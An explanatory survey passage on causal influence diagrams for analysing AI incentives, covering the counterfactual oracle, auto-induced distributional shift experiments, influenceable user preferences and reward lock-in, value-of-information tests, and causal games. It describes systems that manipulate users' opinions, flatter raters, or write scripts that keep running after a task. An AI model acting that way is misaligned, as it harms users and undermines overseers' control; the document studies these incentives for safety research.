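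Designers usually write an AI system's objective themselves, so this approach is most useful when they want the objective to reflect what people value. It doesn't help them find out whether posts change opinions, because the algorithm needs the arrow from posts to opinions as an input. Vassend calls the graph's completeness a tentative assumption and says its truth depends on empirical facts about the system. If the graph turns out to be missing an effect, someone has to add it and work out its value, although the rule shows which other values can stay the same.

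## Why is it hard to draw mechanisms that change?

A diagram that is correct today may be wrong next year, because users' habits change, companies add features, and an agent can alter parts of its own environment. Everitt and colleagues listed changing causal relationships among the limits of their method in 2021. Diagrams handle some changes easily and others badly, depending on what a causal influence diagram holds fixed. It has a fixed list of variables, and each variable other than the decision has one mechanism, or function, and a fixed set of direct causes. The arrows can't form a cycle.

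### Five kinds of change

The recommender provides an example of each kind.

| What changes | Example | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|
| A variable takes a new value | A user becomes polarised | none |
| A function drifts | Polarised users gradually click less | each variable has one function |
| An earlier outcome switches an arrow on or off | A user mutes political posts, which then can't affect their opinions | each variable always has the same direct causes |
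| An effect feeds back on its cause | Opinions affect clicks, and clicks affect opinions | there are no cycles |
| A new variable appears | The service adds comments below each post | the list of variables is complete |

A causal diagram can easily represent a change in a variable's value. The node for opinions already covers every value opinions can have, and the functions give the consequences of each one.

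When a function drifts, the arrows can stay correct while the numbers change. Suppose that school B in the grade example improves, so that 60% of its students earn high grades instead of 30%. As in the earlier case with these figures, observing the school no longer improves the program's accuracy, although the diagram still allows the school to have value of information. A program that learned from the old students will keep predicting "low" for school B, and it will be right 60% of the time overall when it could be right 70% of the time. It is therefore no longer the kind of optimal program that the diagram describes.

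Negative results still hold after this kind of drift because they hold for every set of functions that fits the arrows. They may not hold if a function starts to use a new cause. Value of control has the same restriction, because the agent's new function for a variable can use only the direct causes that the variable already has. Suppose a trading program can see a screen that shows the office temperature. The temperature carries no information about share prices, so the diagram rules out value of control for the screen. Yet the program would profit if someone rewired the screen to show other traders' orders. That profit doesn't count as value of control, because the rewiring would add an arrow.

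### Drawing the cause of a change

A modeller can often deal with a change by adding a node for its cause. If school B improved because it hired a new head teacher, the modeller can draw a node for the head teacher with an arrow to education. The drift then becomes a variable taking a new value. In general, let $S$ be a node with one value for each way that $X$ can work. A single function then replaces all the separate ones:

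$$X = f^X(\mathbf{pa}^X, s, \varepsilon^X)$$

The direct causes of $X$ are now $S$ and every variable that $X$ depends on under at least one value of $S$.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) mentions a medical case where adding a node to the diagram helps. A model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other patients, because hospitals had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors had relied on the prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, the patients' risk would have risen and the prediction would have become wrong. The relationship between asthma and risk would seem to change in a diagram that leaves out treatment. With a node for treatment, asthma and treatment can affect risk in the same way throughout, and only the treatment changes.

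The earlier analysis of reward tampering used the same approach when it gave the reward function its own node, so that the ordinary test applied to it.

This approach requires the modeller to know what could change the system and which variables would matter afterwards. It also makes the tests less precise, because the graph contains every arrow that works under some value of $S$ but doesn't show which arrows work at the same time.

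### An oracle that people either read or score

The counterfactual oracle, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017, shows how this can go wrong. It is meant to stop a question-answering system from gaining by influencing the events it predicts. As Everitt and colleagues described it in 2019, someone submits a question and then flips a biased coin. If the coin comes up heads, people read the answer, and the system's reward is always 0. If it comes up tails, nobody reads the answer. Once the correct answer is available, a machine checks the system's answer and gives it a reward of 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

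Suppose the question is whether a company will go bankrupt within a week. The chance of bankruptcy is 0.2 if people read that the company will survive or read nothing. It rises to 0.9 if they read that it will go bankrupt, because investors lose confidence. The coin comes up heads 99% of the time.

| System | Expected reward for "survive" | Expected reward for "bankrupt" | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
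| Ordinary system, which people both read and score | 0.6 | 0.8 | bankrupt |
| Oracle when people read the answer | 0 | 0 | either |
| Oracle when the machine scores the answer unread | 0.6 | −0.6 | survive |
| Oracle before anyone flips the coin | 0.006 | −0.006 | survive |

The ordinary system predicts bankruptcy and helps cause it, while the oracle predicts survival, which is the more accurate prediction of what happens when nobody reads its answer.

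A single diagram of the oracle needs an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, because people may read the answer, and another from the state of the world to the reward, because the machine may score the answer. The coin has arrows to both the world and the reward. The first two arrows form a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the test allows an instrumental control incentive on the world.

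This system can't have that incentive. Let $W$ be the state of the world and $W_d$ the state that would result from another answer $d$. If people read the answer, the reward is 0, so replacing $W$ with $W_d$ doesn't change it. If they don't read it, the answer has no effect on the world, so $W_d$ equals $W$. In both cases

$$\mathcal{U}_{W_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$$

The equality holds for every setting of the random terms, so it holds for every policy and every bias of the coin, no matter how easily the answers sway investors.

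Each arrow has a real effect, but never when the other one does, so no effects have to cancel out as they did in the earlier examples. Researchers call this context-specific independence, because an arrow has an effect only when some other variable, here the coin, takes certain values. Deleting either arrow would make the diagram wrong about one side of the coin. With both arrows, the diagram also fits other systems, including one that people always read and score. That system has the incentive, so the test correctly indicates that some model of the diagram has it.

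### Two diagrams instead of one

Everitt and colleagues drew a separate diagram for each result of the coin toss. No arrows lead to the reward in the diagram where people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world in the diagram where the machine scores it. Neither diagram contains a path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the test for instrumental control gives the right result in both.

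The 2019 paper used the test for value of control instead. The world still meets that test in the scored diagram, because it affects the reward. The system would gain from controlling what happens to the company, but it has no means of doing so. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability.

Separating the diagrams also removes information. In the diagram for answers that people read, nothing affects the reward, so a nonsense answer earns as much as a true one. The oracle's answers are useful only because it has to choose them without knowing whether anyone will read them. It therefore uses one policy for both cases, and the scored cases determine that policy. Neither diagram shows that the two cases share a policy. If the oracle could tell from a question's wording that people would read the answer, it could reply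 with anything and lose no reward.

The diagram no longer includes the coin either. In the example, a system that could make the coin always come up tails would raise its expected reward from 0.006 to 0.6. If alarming answers led the operators to score more of the later questions, the system might gain by giving such answers, but a diagram without the coin has no node where this incentive could appear.

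The diagrams also don't show how one question affects the next. If people read a prediction today and the company fails, tomorrow's question about its suppliers may be easier to answer. A path then runs from today's answer through the state of the world to tomorrow's reward. Every arrow on that path can be active at once, because people read today's answer and the machine scores tomorrow's. The oracle avoids this problem only if the system gives no weight to tomorrow's reward when it answers today's question.

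Each diagram also assumes that the switch works perfectly. Suppose that someone reads the answer anyway in 5% of the scored cases. Predicting bankruptcy would then raise the chance of bankruptcy across all scored cases from 0.2 to 0.235. If the oracle predicted survival but the chance of bankruptcy were still 0.235, its expected reward in a scored case would fall from 0.6 to 0.53. The incentive on the world therefore returns, although the oracle still does best to predict survival.

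The number of diagrams grows quickly with the number of switches. Ten independent switches with two positions each would need up to 1,024 diagrams, and the modeller would also have to track which decisions the diagrams share.

### Feedback over time

Feedback conflicts with the rule against cycles. The posts a recommender shows affect users' opinions, opinions affect clicks, and clicks affect which posts it shows next. The modeller can avoid the cycle by drawing a separate copy of each variable for every time step. Monday's posts affect Monday's opinions and clicks, which affect Tuesday's posts.

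The same method helps when an arrow points in different directions for different people. Some users may click because of their opinions, as in Model A, while others form opinions from what they click. A single node for opinions would need arrows both to and from clicks. With separate nodes for opinions before and after the click, all the arrows can point forwards in time.

A diagram of a year of daily posts, opinions and clicks needs 1,095 nodes. Of these, 365 are decisions, which the single-decision tests can't handle without the simplifications described earlier. The modeller must also choose which later rewards count as the utility of today's decision. If only today's clicks count, no path runs from today's posts through tomorrow's opinions to the utility, so the test rules out an incentive to change those opinions. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on how the system learns.

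### Systems that change their own data

Krueger and colleagues studied this question by experiment. They use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A recommender can cause such a shift by changing users' interests or by driving some users away. The shift may be desirable, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted.

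On one definition, an incentive is present when some behaviour would improve a system's performance. The incentive is hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is revealed. So if a recommender considers only the next click, its incentive to change its future users should stay hidden.

To test this, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

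| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. After the first round, an agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set the agent's learning rule to ignore all future rewards, so the agent should defect. If it cooperates more often than it defects, it fails the test.

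In a second test, the system predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if one of the predictions exceeds 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but makes the next round easier.

Systems with an ordinary learning rule passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Systems trained this way often failed, especially when the population was large, even though the environment and the measure of performance were the same as before.

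One explanation is that population-based training compares results over several rounds, so it favours copies whose earlier moves led to a good position. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a different outer procedure, which maximised the reward summed over an interval. That procedure produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round.

But population-based training produced cooperation even when the interval was a single round. The researchers suggest that it picks up a correlation between cooperating now and being in a better position, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. They found the same effect in Q-learning that ignored future rewards and had no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

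A diagram that treats each move as a separate decision does not show this incentive, because the present move has no effect on the previous one. The incentive appears if the modeller draws the agent's whole policy as the decision. The policy determines both moves, so a path runs from the policy through the previous move to the present reward. To choose the right diagram, the modeller has to know that training in effect compares policies that persist from round to round. A modeller who knew only that the agent ignored future rewards would probably choose the wrong one.

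Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users of several types chose whether to use the service and which articles to click. The simulation was built so that users became more interested in the topic of the article the system put at the top, and those who liked that article became more loyal. The researchers compared 20 runs with population-based training to 20 without it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated.

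Because the simulated users always drift, the experiment is evidence only that the training method can increase the drift. Whether it did depended on how accurately the system predicted clicks. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training at low accuracy, and more only when accuracy was above 60%. Designers who test a weak system may therefore get no warning of what a stronger one would do.

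The researchers also tried moving each system to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that any benefit from a change it caused went to another system. In a diagram, the arrow from a system's action then leads to another system's next situation instead of its own. This swapping greatly reduced the unwanted behaviour in the two small tests, though with ten systems and an interval of one round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

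### Whose preferences should count?

Sometimes the standard by which people judge the system changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning to cover this. Besides the state of the world, the extended model has a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same action can be good under one value of $\theta$ and bad under another.

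In the main example, a system can expose a user, Bob, to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Natural Bob rates exposure at −100 and doing nothing at 10, while influenced Bob rates them at 100 and −100. The table gives the total over three steps when Bob starts in his natural state.

| Preferences that rate each step | Always do nothing | Always expose Bob | Best policy |
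|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at that step | 30 | 100 | expose |
| Bob's preferences at the end | 30 | 300 | expose |
| Bob's preferences at the start | 30 | −300 | do nothing |

A modeller can show how Bob's preferences change by drawing a node for them at every step, with arrows from the system's actions. But the modeller must also draw arrows from some of these nodes to the utility, and each row of the table needs different arrows. A path runs from an action through Bob's preferences to the utility if his later preferences are used to rate the system's actions, but not if only his starting preferences count. The test for instrumental control works correctly on all three diagrams, but no experiment on Bob can show which diagram the designers ought to use.

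Ordinary training methods make this choice implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that training a recommender to maximise clicks over time uses the preferences users have at each moment, because users click on what they want at the time. Training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers is closer to using their final preferences, which gives the chatbot a reason to flatter them. The proposal to reward the recommender for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions favours the user's earlier preferences.

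A person's starting preferences can be bad ones to optimize for, even though they may seem the safest choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content. Even if he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would try to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

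Measuring a robot's success by a person's starting preferences doesn't always remove the incentive to influence later ones either. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a person who at first cares about the score and about delivering plates, but not about handling onions. Handling an onion makes the person like onions more, so they would then spend less time on plates. A robot that serves the person's starting preferences therefore has a reason to stop them from picking up an onion, even when picking one up would raise the score. On a diagram, the person's later preferences no longer affect how the robot's success is measured, but they still affect what the person does, and the test would flag that path.

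In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into a life he then rates at −10 per step. The change in his preferences need not be a means to anything. Carroll and colleagues still count it as an incentive to influence him, because they ask whether every optimal policy changes a person's preferences compared with doing nothing. Their definition is close to Carey's impact incentive with inaction as the baseline.

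Making the system short-sighted doesn't avoid the choice. If Bob's preferences at each step count, the total reward over two steps is 0 with exposure and 20 without it. Each further step adds 100 with exposure and only 10 without it, so exposure is better over three steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible sets of preferences and an irreversible change between them. If the reward available after the change is higher on average, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. But a short horizon can also create incentives. Clickbait gets a click now but loses users' trust later, so only a system that ignores the future would choose it.

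They compare eight objectives and find that each can lead to undesirable influence or excessive caution. One uses the preferences people would have had without the system, much as path-specific objectives do. It can't reward the system for helping people improve on those preferences, and it still leads the system to push the reluctant poet into poetry. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

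Knowing every number in the model isn't enough to decide whether an AI should influence someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer that can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana dislikes nudges, but energised Diana wants them, even for times when she is tired. Her case has the same states, actions, rewards and probabilities as Bob's. Many people would side with natural Bob, who doesn't want to be influenced, and with energised Diana, who is glad that she was, but no rule that uses only the mathematical model can side with both.

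Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model leaving out what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the influence is deceptive. But they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice. A modeller could add a node for deception, but someone would first have to decide that deception matters, and how much, and the diagram can't be used to decide either.

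The diagram is straightforward to draw once somebody has decided how to rate a whole sequence of events. Carroll and colleagues prove that any such decision turns the problem into an ordinary one with a fixed reward function, if necessary by recording the full history in the state. Their examples are deliberately simple, and they assume that the designers know all of a person's possible reward functions and how each action would change them. They argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the person's earlier and later selves still disagree even when the designers know all this.

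### Variables that don't exist yet

A modeller can prepare for a new variable by drawing it in advance. For example, if the service may add comments, the diagram can include a node for comments whose value is "none" until the service adds them. This works only if someone has thought of the variable beforehand.

Agents that write software make this harder because they can create new variables themselves. For example, a coding agent might write a script that runs every night and changes a company's files. The script has its own inputs and effects, and it may keep running after the agent has finished. A diagram drawn before the task could not have included that particular script.

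If the modeller draws one general node for "programs the agent has written", it would need arrows to nearly every other variable on the company's computers, because such programs might affect almost anything there. The test would then allow an instrumental control incentive on almost all of those variables, including many that no program the agent actually writes would affect. If the modeller leaves the node out, the diagram would rule out incentives that the agent could acquire by writing a few lines of code.

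## Which methods represent changing mechanisms, and what do they cost?

A causal influence diagram uses the same variables and arrows in every situation. Other kinds of model let these vary, and most of them are older than the work on AI incentives. They differ in which changes they can show, how large they become, and whether anyone has worked out how to read incentives from them.

### The oracle as a tree

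A decision tree gives each possible course of events its own branch, so one branch can contain causes that another lacks. With the counterfactual oracle, for example, a coin decides whether people read its answer or a machine scores it. For the question about a company's bankruptcy, the tree splits on the coin, then on the answer, then on what happens to the company, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ complete branches. The probabilities below assume the system gives the answer shown.

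| Coin | Answer | Company | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | survive | survives | 0.792 | 0 |
| read | survive | goes bankrupt | 0.198 | 0 |
| read | bankrupt | survives | 0.099 | 0 |
| read | bankrupt | goes bankrupt | 0.891 | 0 |
| scored | survive | survives | 0.008 | 1 |
| scored | survive | goes bankrupt | 0.002 | −1 |
| scored | bankrupt | survives | 0.008 | −1 |
| scored | bankrupt | goes bankrupt | 0.002 | 1 |

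As before, the system has no incentive to influence the company, because its answer never affects the company's fate when that fate affects the reward.

The coin lands before the system answers, so the game tree has two points at which the system chooses. The modeller joins them into an "information set", which means the system can't tell them apart and must follow the same rule at both. The two separate diagrams that Everitt and colleagues drew for the oracle left out this connection.

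An analyst who wanted only the best answer could stop the tree at "read", where the reward is always 0. This would cut the eight branches to five, but the tree would no longer show that a published prediction of bankruptcy raises the company's risk.

This line of work has no general graphical test for incentives in trees. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that someone might develop one. Without it, an analyst has to apply each incentive's definition to the numbers in the tree, because the tree's shape isn't enough. For example, the oracle's tree would have the same shape even if a scored answer leaked and changed the company's chances.

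Chain event graphs, which are compressed trees, help with this. The modeller gives the same colour to points where the next event has the same probabilities, and merges points whose whole futures match. In the oracle example, the two points after scoring where the company's fate is decided would share a colour. The modeller can know that both points have the same probabilities without knowing that those are 0.2 and 0.8. Together with the zero rewards, the shared colour rules out the incentive whatever the probabilities are, but this argument applies only to this graph.

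The main drawback of a tree is its size. Adding a second question with its own coin, answer and outcome raises the number of branches from 8 to 64, and ten questions produce more than a billion. An influence diagram of the ten questions needs only 40 nodes. A chain event graph is smaller than the tree only when different branches have matching futures.

### Labels that switch arrows off

A modeller can also keep a single diagram and label each arrow with the condition under which it has an effect. This relies on context-specific independence, which Boutilier and others described in 1996 for Bayesian networks. In the oracle's diagram, the arrow from the answer to the company is labelled "read", and the arrows from the answer and the company to the reward are labelled "scored". To analyse one setting of the coin, the modeller deletes the arrows that have no effect in that setting and applies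 the ordinary rules to the rest.

The labelled diagram gives a more precise test for instrumental control incentives, provided that the decision can't affect the switch. If no setting leaves a path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, the earlier argument about missing paths applies within each setting, so there is no incentive. If a setting that can occur does leave such a path, at least one model that fits the labels has the incentive. One such model uses the earlier copying model in that setting and sets the utility to 0 in all the others. For the oracle, the labelled diagram gives the same correct answer as the two separate diagrams.

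Checking one setting at a time doesn't work for value of information, because an observation can be useful as a clue to which arrows are on. Suppose that "yes" earns a reward in one setting and "no" earns it in the other, the two settings are equally likely, and a lamp shows which one applies. The lamp never changes within a setting, so checking each setting separately would find that it has no value. But an agent that sees the lamp always earns the reward, while one that doesn't earns it half the time.

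Asymmetric influence diagrams extend this idea to decisions and observations that exist only in some circumstances. In the earlier medical example, a test result exists only if the doctor orders the test. An ordinary diagram needs a dummy result, "no test", whereas an asymmetric one can show when the result exists.

Labels take up little room, and a computer can check every setting of the switches on one drawing. The main drawback is that a label that turns an arrow off is as strong an assumption as a missing arrow. If scored answers sometimes leak, the label "read" on the arrow from the answer to the company is wrong, and the test will miss the resulting incentive.

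### One copy of each variable per step

When a diagram has a copy of each variable for every time step, the number of nodes grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the number of information links can grow much faster. If the recommender remembers every earlier post and click, its decision on day $t$ has $2(t-1)$ information links, for a total of 132,860 over a year. A recommender that sees only the previous day's clicks has 364 over the same period.

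The policies grow even faster. If each day's post and click can each take only two values, the rule for day 11 has to cover $2^{20}$ possible histories, or about a million. Dropping one useless observation halves that number, so decision analysts wanted tests for useless observations long before anyone applied such tests to AI safety.

With several decisions, the value of an observation is the difference it makes when the agent can choose all its decision rules afresh. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed a test for this in 2000. You apply the single-decision test to each information link and delete a link that it shows to be useless. You repeat this until no useless links are found, because deleting one link can make another useless. The order of the deletions doesn't matter, and Nilsson and Lauritzen proved that the agent loses nothing by ignoring the deleted links. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt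 (2022) proved in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* that if a link from a variable other than a decision survives, the observation has value in at least one model that fits the diagram.

This result applies only to soluble diagrams. In these, the decisions have an order in which the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the decisions before it. Write $\Pi^{<i}$ for the rules at the decisions before $D^i$, $\mathbf{U}(D^i)$ for the utilities downstream of $D^i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$ for $D^i$ together with everything the agent observes there. The condition is

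$$\Pi^{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D^i) \mid \mathbf{Fa}(D^i)$$

An agent that remembers all its past decisions and observations always meets this condition, but the recommender that sees only yesterday's clicks does not. To judge what users now think from Monday's clicks, it would have to know which posts they saw on Monday, and that depends on the rule it followed then. The theorem therefore covers the recommender with 132,860 information links but not the one with 364.

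### Observations that help a later decision

The proof is harder when the agent makes several decisions, because a later decision can make up for what the agent didn't know earlier. In a small game adapted from van Merwijk and colleagues' construction, someone flips a coin, and there are two boxes, marked heads and tails. On Monday the agent picks a box. On Tuesday it sees the coin and names a box, and it earns 1 point if the box it names matches the coin. Seeing the coin on Monday as well wouldn't help, because the agent can already earn the point on Tuesday.

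To make Monday's observation valuable, the game needs a second reward. Each box contains a ball that is equally likely to be red or black, and the agent sees only the ball in the box it picked on Monday. On Tuesday it earns another point for stating the colour of the ball in the box it names. An agent that sees the coin on Monday picks the matching box and earns 2 points. An agent that doesn't see it picks the matching box half the time. Otherwise, it does best to name the matching box and guess the colour, which earns 1.5 points on average. Its average across both cases is 1.75, so seeing the coin on Monday is worth 0.25 points. The general proof repeats this construction along a chain of decisions, so that at each later decision the agent has a reason to pass on its earlier choice.

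Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to a model with three time steps, in which a person suggests an action to an AI system before each of its two choices. The test keeps both links from suggestion to choice, so the suggestions can be worth observing. This agrees with an earlier claim that such a system can learn about its reward from the person's orders. Van Merwijk and colleagues also added the test to PyCID, which previously handled value of information for only one decision.

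The theorem doesn't cover whether an agent benefits from remembering its own earlier decisions. The test can keep a link from one decision to a later one even when the agent gains nothing from observing the first. For example, if two decisions alone determine the utility, the agent can choose the best pair in advance.

In other cases memory is essential. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin flip before its first decision but sees only that first decision before its second. It earns 1 if the second decision matches the coin. It can always succeed by copying the coin in its first decision, but without that record it succeeds half the time. The diagram isn't soluble, because what the agent can infer about the coin from its first decision depends on the rule it followed when making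 it.

For diagrams like this one, Lee and Bareinboim published a more powerful test in 2020, which can show that some observations and some past decisions are worthless. It is not known whether the test is complete, but Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions is necessary. Their proof applies to diagrams in which every decision can affect the outcome and every observation carries information about the outcome beyond what the others carry. If the condition fails for every observation in such a diagram, each observation has value in some model.

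Hidden messages make such proofs difficult. An agent might see two clues, combine them and pass on the result through an intermediate decision, leaving one of the clues with no value later. Carey and colleagues avoid this by choosing models in which the intermediate decision has too few options to carry the whole result. They also present diagrams in which it is hard to prove that an observation can have value, and these could help show that the test is incomplete.

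These results all concern value of information, and van Merwijk and colleagues left the other three incentives to future work. But information also matters for control when an agent influences a variable through its own later decisions. Carey and colleagues point out that an agent can intend to manipulate a variable by such a route only if, at each of its decisions along the route, the observation on the route is valuable. A better test for worthless observations could therefore also rule out some kinds of manipulation.

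### Rules that respond to one another

A causal game represents several agents whose decision rules depend on one another. In the version from *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, every variable has a mechanism variable, as in the mouse example. Only arrows between mechanism variables may form cycles.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) illustrates this with a classic example from economics. A worker, who is either hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only the worker's education and decides whether to offer a job. The job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy worker and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker, so it should hire anyone whose chance of being hard-working is above one third.

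An equilibrium is a pair of decision rules that neither side could improve on by changing only its own. If half of all workers are hard-working, the game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the firm hires everyone and nobody goes to university, while in another the firm hires only graduates and everybody goes. Each side's best rule depends on the other's, so the two decision rules form a cycle, and the payoffs don't determine which equilibrium occurs.

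The effect of a change depends on who knows about it in advance. Suppose the firm has been hiring everyone, and a new law makes it hire only graduates.

| Situation | Worker's average payoff | Firm's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The firm hires everyone | 5 | 0.5 |
| The law arrives after workers have chosen | 0 | −0.5 |
| Workers know about the law before they choose | 3.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row nobody has a degree, so the firm rejects everyone. In the third row everybody gets a degree. Earlier work on causal games assumed that either all the agents see a change before they choose their rules or none of them do. Mishra and colleagues let each agent see a different set of changes. They also prove that any intervention can be built from four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable. In principle these operations cover a service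 that adds comments below its posts, but the modeller has to specify what the comments depend on and what they affect. The arrows between mechanisms may also change afterwards.

Causal games have a sound and complete graphical test for which mechanisms an agent's best decision rule depends on, if all the agents respond optimally to one another. Everitt and colleagues described in 2019 how this relates to incentives. Another agent's decision is relevant to yours, roughly, when you would gain by observing the rule behind it. The test therefore detects whether information about a mechanism is valuable, but not whether an agent gains by controlling a variable.

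To identify control incentives, an analyst can fix the firm's rule and apply the single-agent definition to the worker. If the firm hires only graduates, the worker has an instrumental control incentive on the job offer, because it would lose 5 if it received the offer it would have got without a degree. If the firm hires everyone, the worker's education doesn't affect the offer, so the worker has no such incentive. The payoffs and the arrows between ordinary variables are the same in both cases. The incentive depends on which equilibrium the players have reached, which the diagram doesn't show.

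Deleting useless information links can also hide some of the ways that agents in a game might behave, which can't happen with a single agent. Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Milch and Koller that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original. But the original may have equilibria that the reduced game lacks.

Adding mechanism nodes expands the job example from 5 nodes and 7 arrows to 10 nodes and 18 arrows. The modeller also has to assume how each agent chooses its rule. Still, a causal game is often much smaller than the game tree for the same problem. It can also reveal more subgames, which are parts of the game that can be solved separately. This can let the modeller rule out more threats that an agent would have no reason to carry out.

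### Feedback and steady states

Cyclic causal models allow loops between ordinary variables as well. Let $P$ be the share of users who are polarised and $C$ the share who click, and suppose each affects the other:

$$P = 0.1 + 0.5\,C, \qquad C = 0.3 + 0.4\,P$$

The only solution is $P = 0.3125$ and $C = 0.425$. If both coefficients were 1, the equations would contradict each other and have no solution. Other cyclic models have several solutions. Bongers and others set out a general theory of cyclic models in 2021, including conditions under which they behave much like acyclic ones.

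If a cyclic model has exactly one solution, and still does after every intervention, a variable can't respond to a decision that has no path to it, so a missing path still rules out an instrumental control incentive. The other three incentive tests rely on d-separation, which can give wrong answers when there are cycles. The 2021 proofs that the four tests are complete all assume an acyclic graph.

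A loop without time steps usually describes a system that has settled, which can mislead readers about the effects of an intervention. Denver Dash showed that intervening on a changing system and then letting it settle may give a different result from letting it settle first and then intervening on a model of the settled state.

For example, suppose each day 100 people join an online service and 1% of its members leave. Membership settles at 10,000, at which point 100 people leave each day. In the settled state, daily departures always equal daily applications, and membership is 100 times daily departures. A modeller who reads these equations causally would draw arrows from applications to departures and from departures to membership.

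Suppose an agent can cap membership, and its objective is to minimize departures. The steady-state diagram has no arrow from membership to departures, so the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on membership. But if the agent halves membership by capping it at 5,000 and putting other applicants on a waiting list, departures also halve, to 50 a day. A diagram of the daily process would show the path from membership to departures. The steady-state diagram omits it because its equations describe the service correctly only while nobody interferes with it.

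Time steps avoid this mistake, but the modeller has to choose their length. Aalen and others argued in 2016 that an acyclic graph of occasional measurements can misrepresent a continuous process. Suppose political posts change opinions only by making users angry, and a service measures anger once each evening. If users are angry all day but calm by evening, the posts will have no effect on measured anger and will seem to change opinions directly. A diagram based on these measurements would rule out an incentive to make users angry, even if posts could affect clicks only through anger. Hourly measurements would reduce the problem, but a diagram of hourly posts, opinions and clicks over a year would need 26,280 nodes.

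Boeken and Mooij avoid choosing a step length by letting each variable in a causal model stand for a whole trajectory over time. A single node can then represent a user's opinions throughout the year, and the model can include loops between nodes. Their models describe how processes affect one another but don't include decision-makers with utilities. An incentive test would need a definition of what the agent observes at each moment and when it can act on those observations.

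### One period, repeated

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, Benthall and Lujan (2026) keep long diagrams small by drawing one period and reusing it. The diagram assigns no function or probabilities to the period's starting variables. Instead, the modeller specifies which variables at the end of one period supply the starting values for the next, and which variable sets how much the future counts. For the recommender, users' opinions at the end of one day would become their opinions at the start of the next. A few nodes could then replace the 1,095 in the diagram of a full year.

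The functions are the same in every period, so any change has to come from a variable that carries over, and a change that nobody anticipated can't appear. In one example, a consumer lives for two periods and enjoys a given level of spending less if they spent more in the past. Savings would otherwise be the only link between the two periods, but this habit means that past spending has to carry over too. In general, each additional way the past affects the future adds a variable to the link between periods.

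The framework does have a graphical test, but it checks whether the second part of a problem can be solved before the first. The condition is that the second part's decisions and observations d-separate the linking variables from that part's utilities. If each part has 1,000 possible policies and the linking variables have 10 possible values, solving the second part first reduces the work from a million combinations to about 11,000. The test shows that later rules don't depend on earlier ones, but not what the agent would gain by observing or influencing anything.

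A designer can still use the repeated diagram to rule out an instrumental control incentive on a variable. The designer follows the arrows from the decision, going from the end of each period to the start of the next wherever a variable carries over. If no such route reaches a utility node through the variable in question, the full-length diagram has no such path either, and the incentive is impossible.

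Value of information is harder to assess because Benthall and Lujan deliberately allow agents that forget. One of their agents sees its present resources but not whether its latest income is temporary or lasting, and it remembers nothing from earlier periods. Another chooses how accurately to remember and pays for greater accuracy. These models represent people and firms with limited memory more realistically, but forgetful agents often have insoluble diagrams, and the 2022 completeness theorem doesn't apply to those.

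### A new graph at every step

Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Process Models*, let the arrows change from step to step. They study physical scenes such as billiards, where most balls don't affect each other most of the time. A fixed diagram needs an arrow for every possible collision, so with 16 balls it has to cover 120 pairs at each step, even if none touch.

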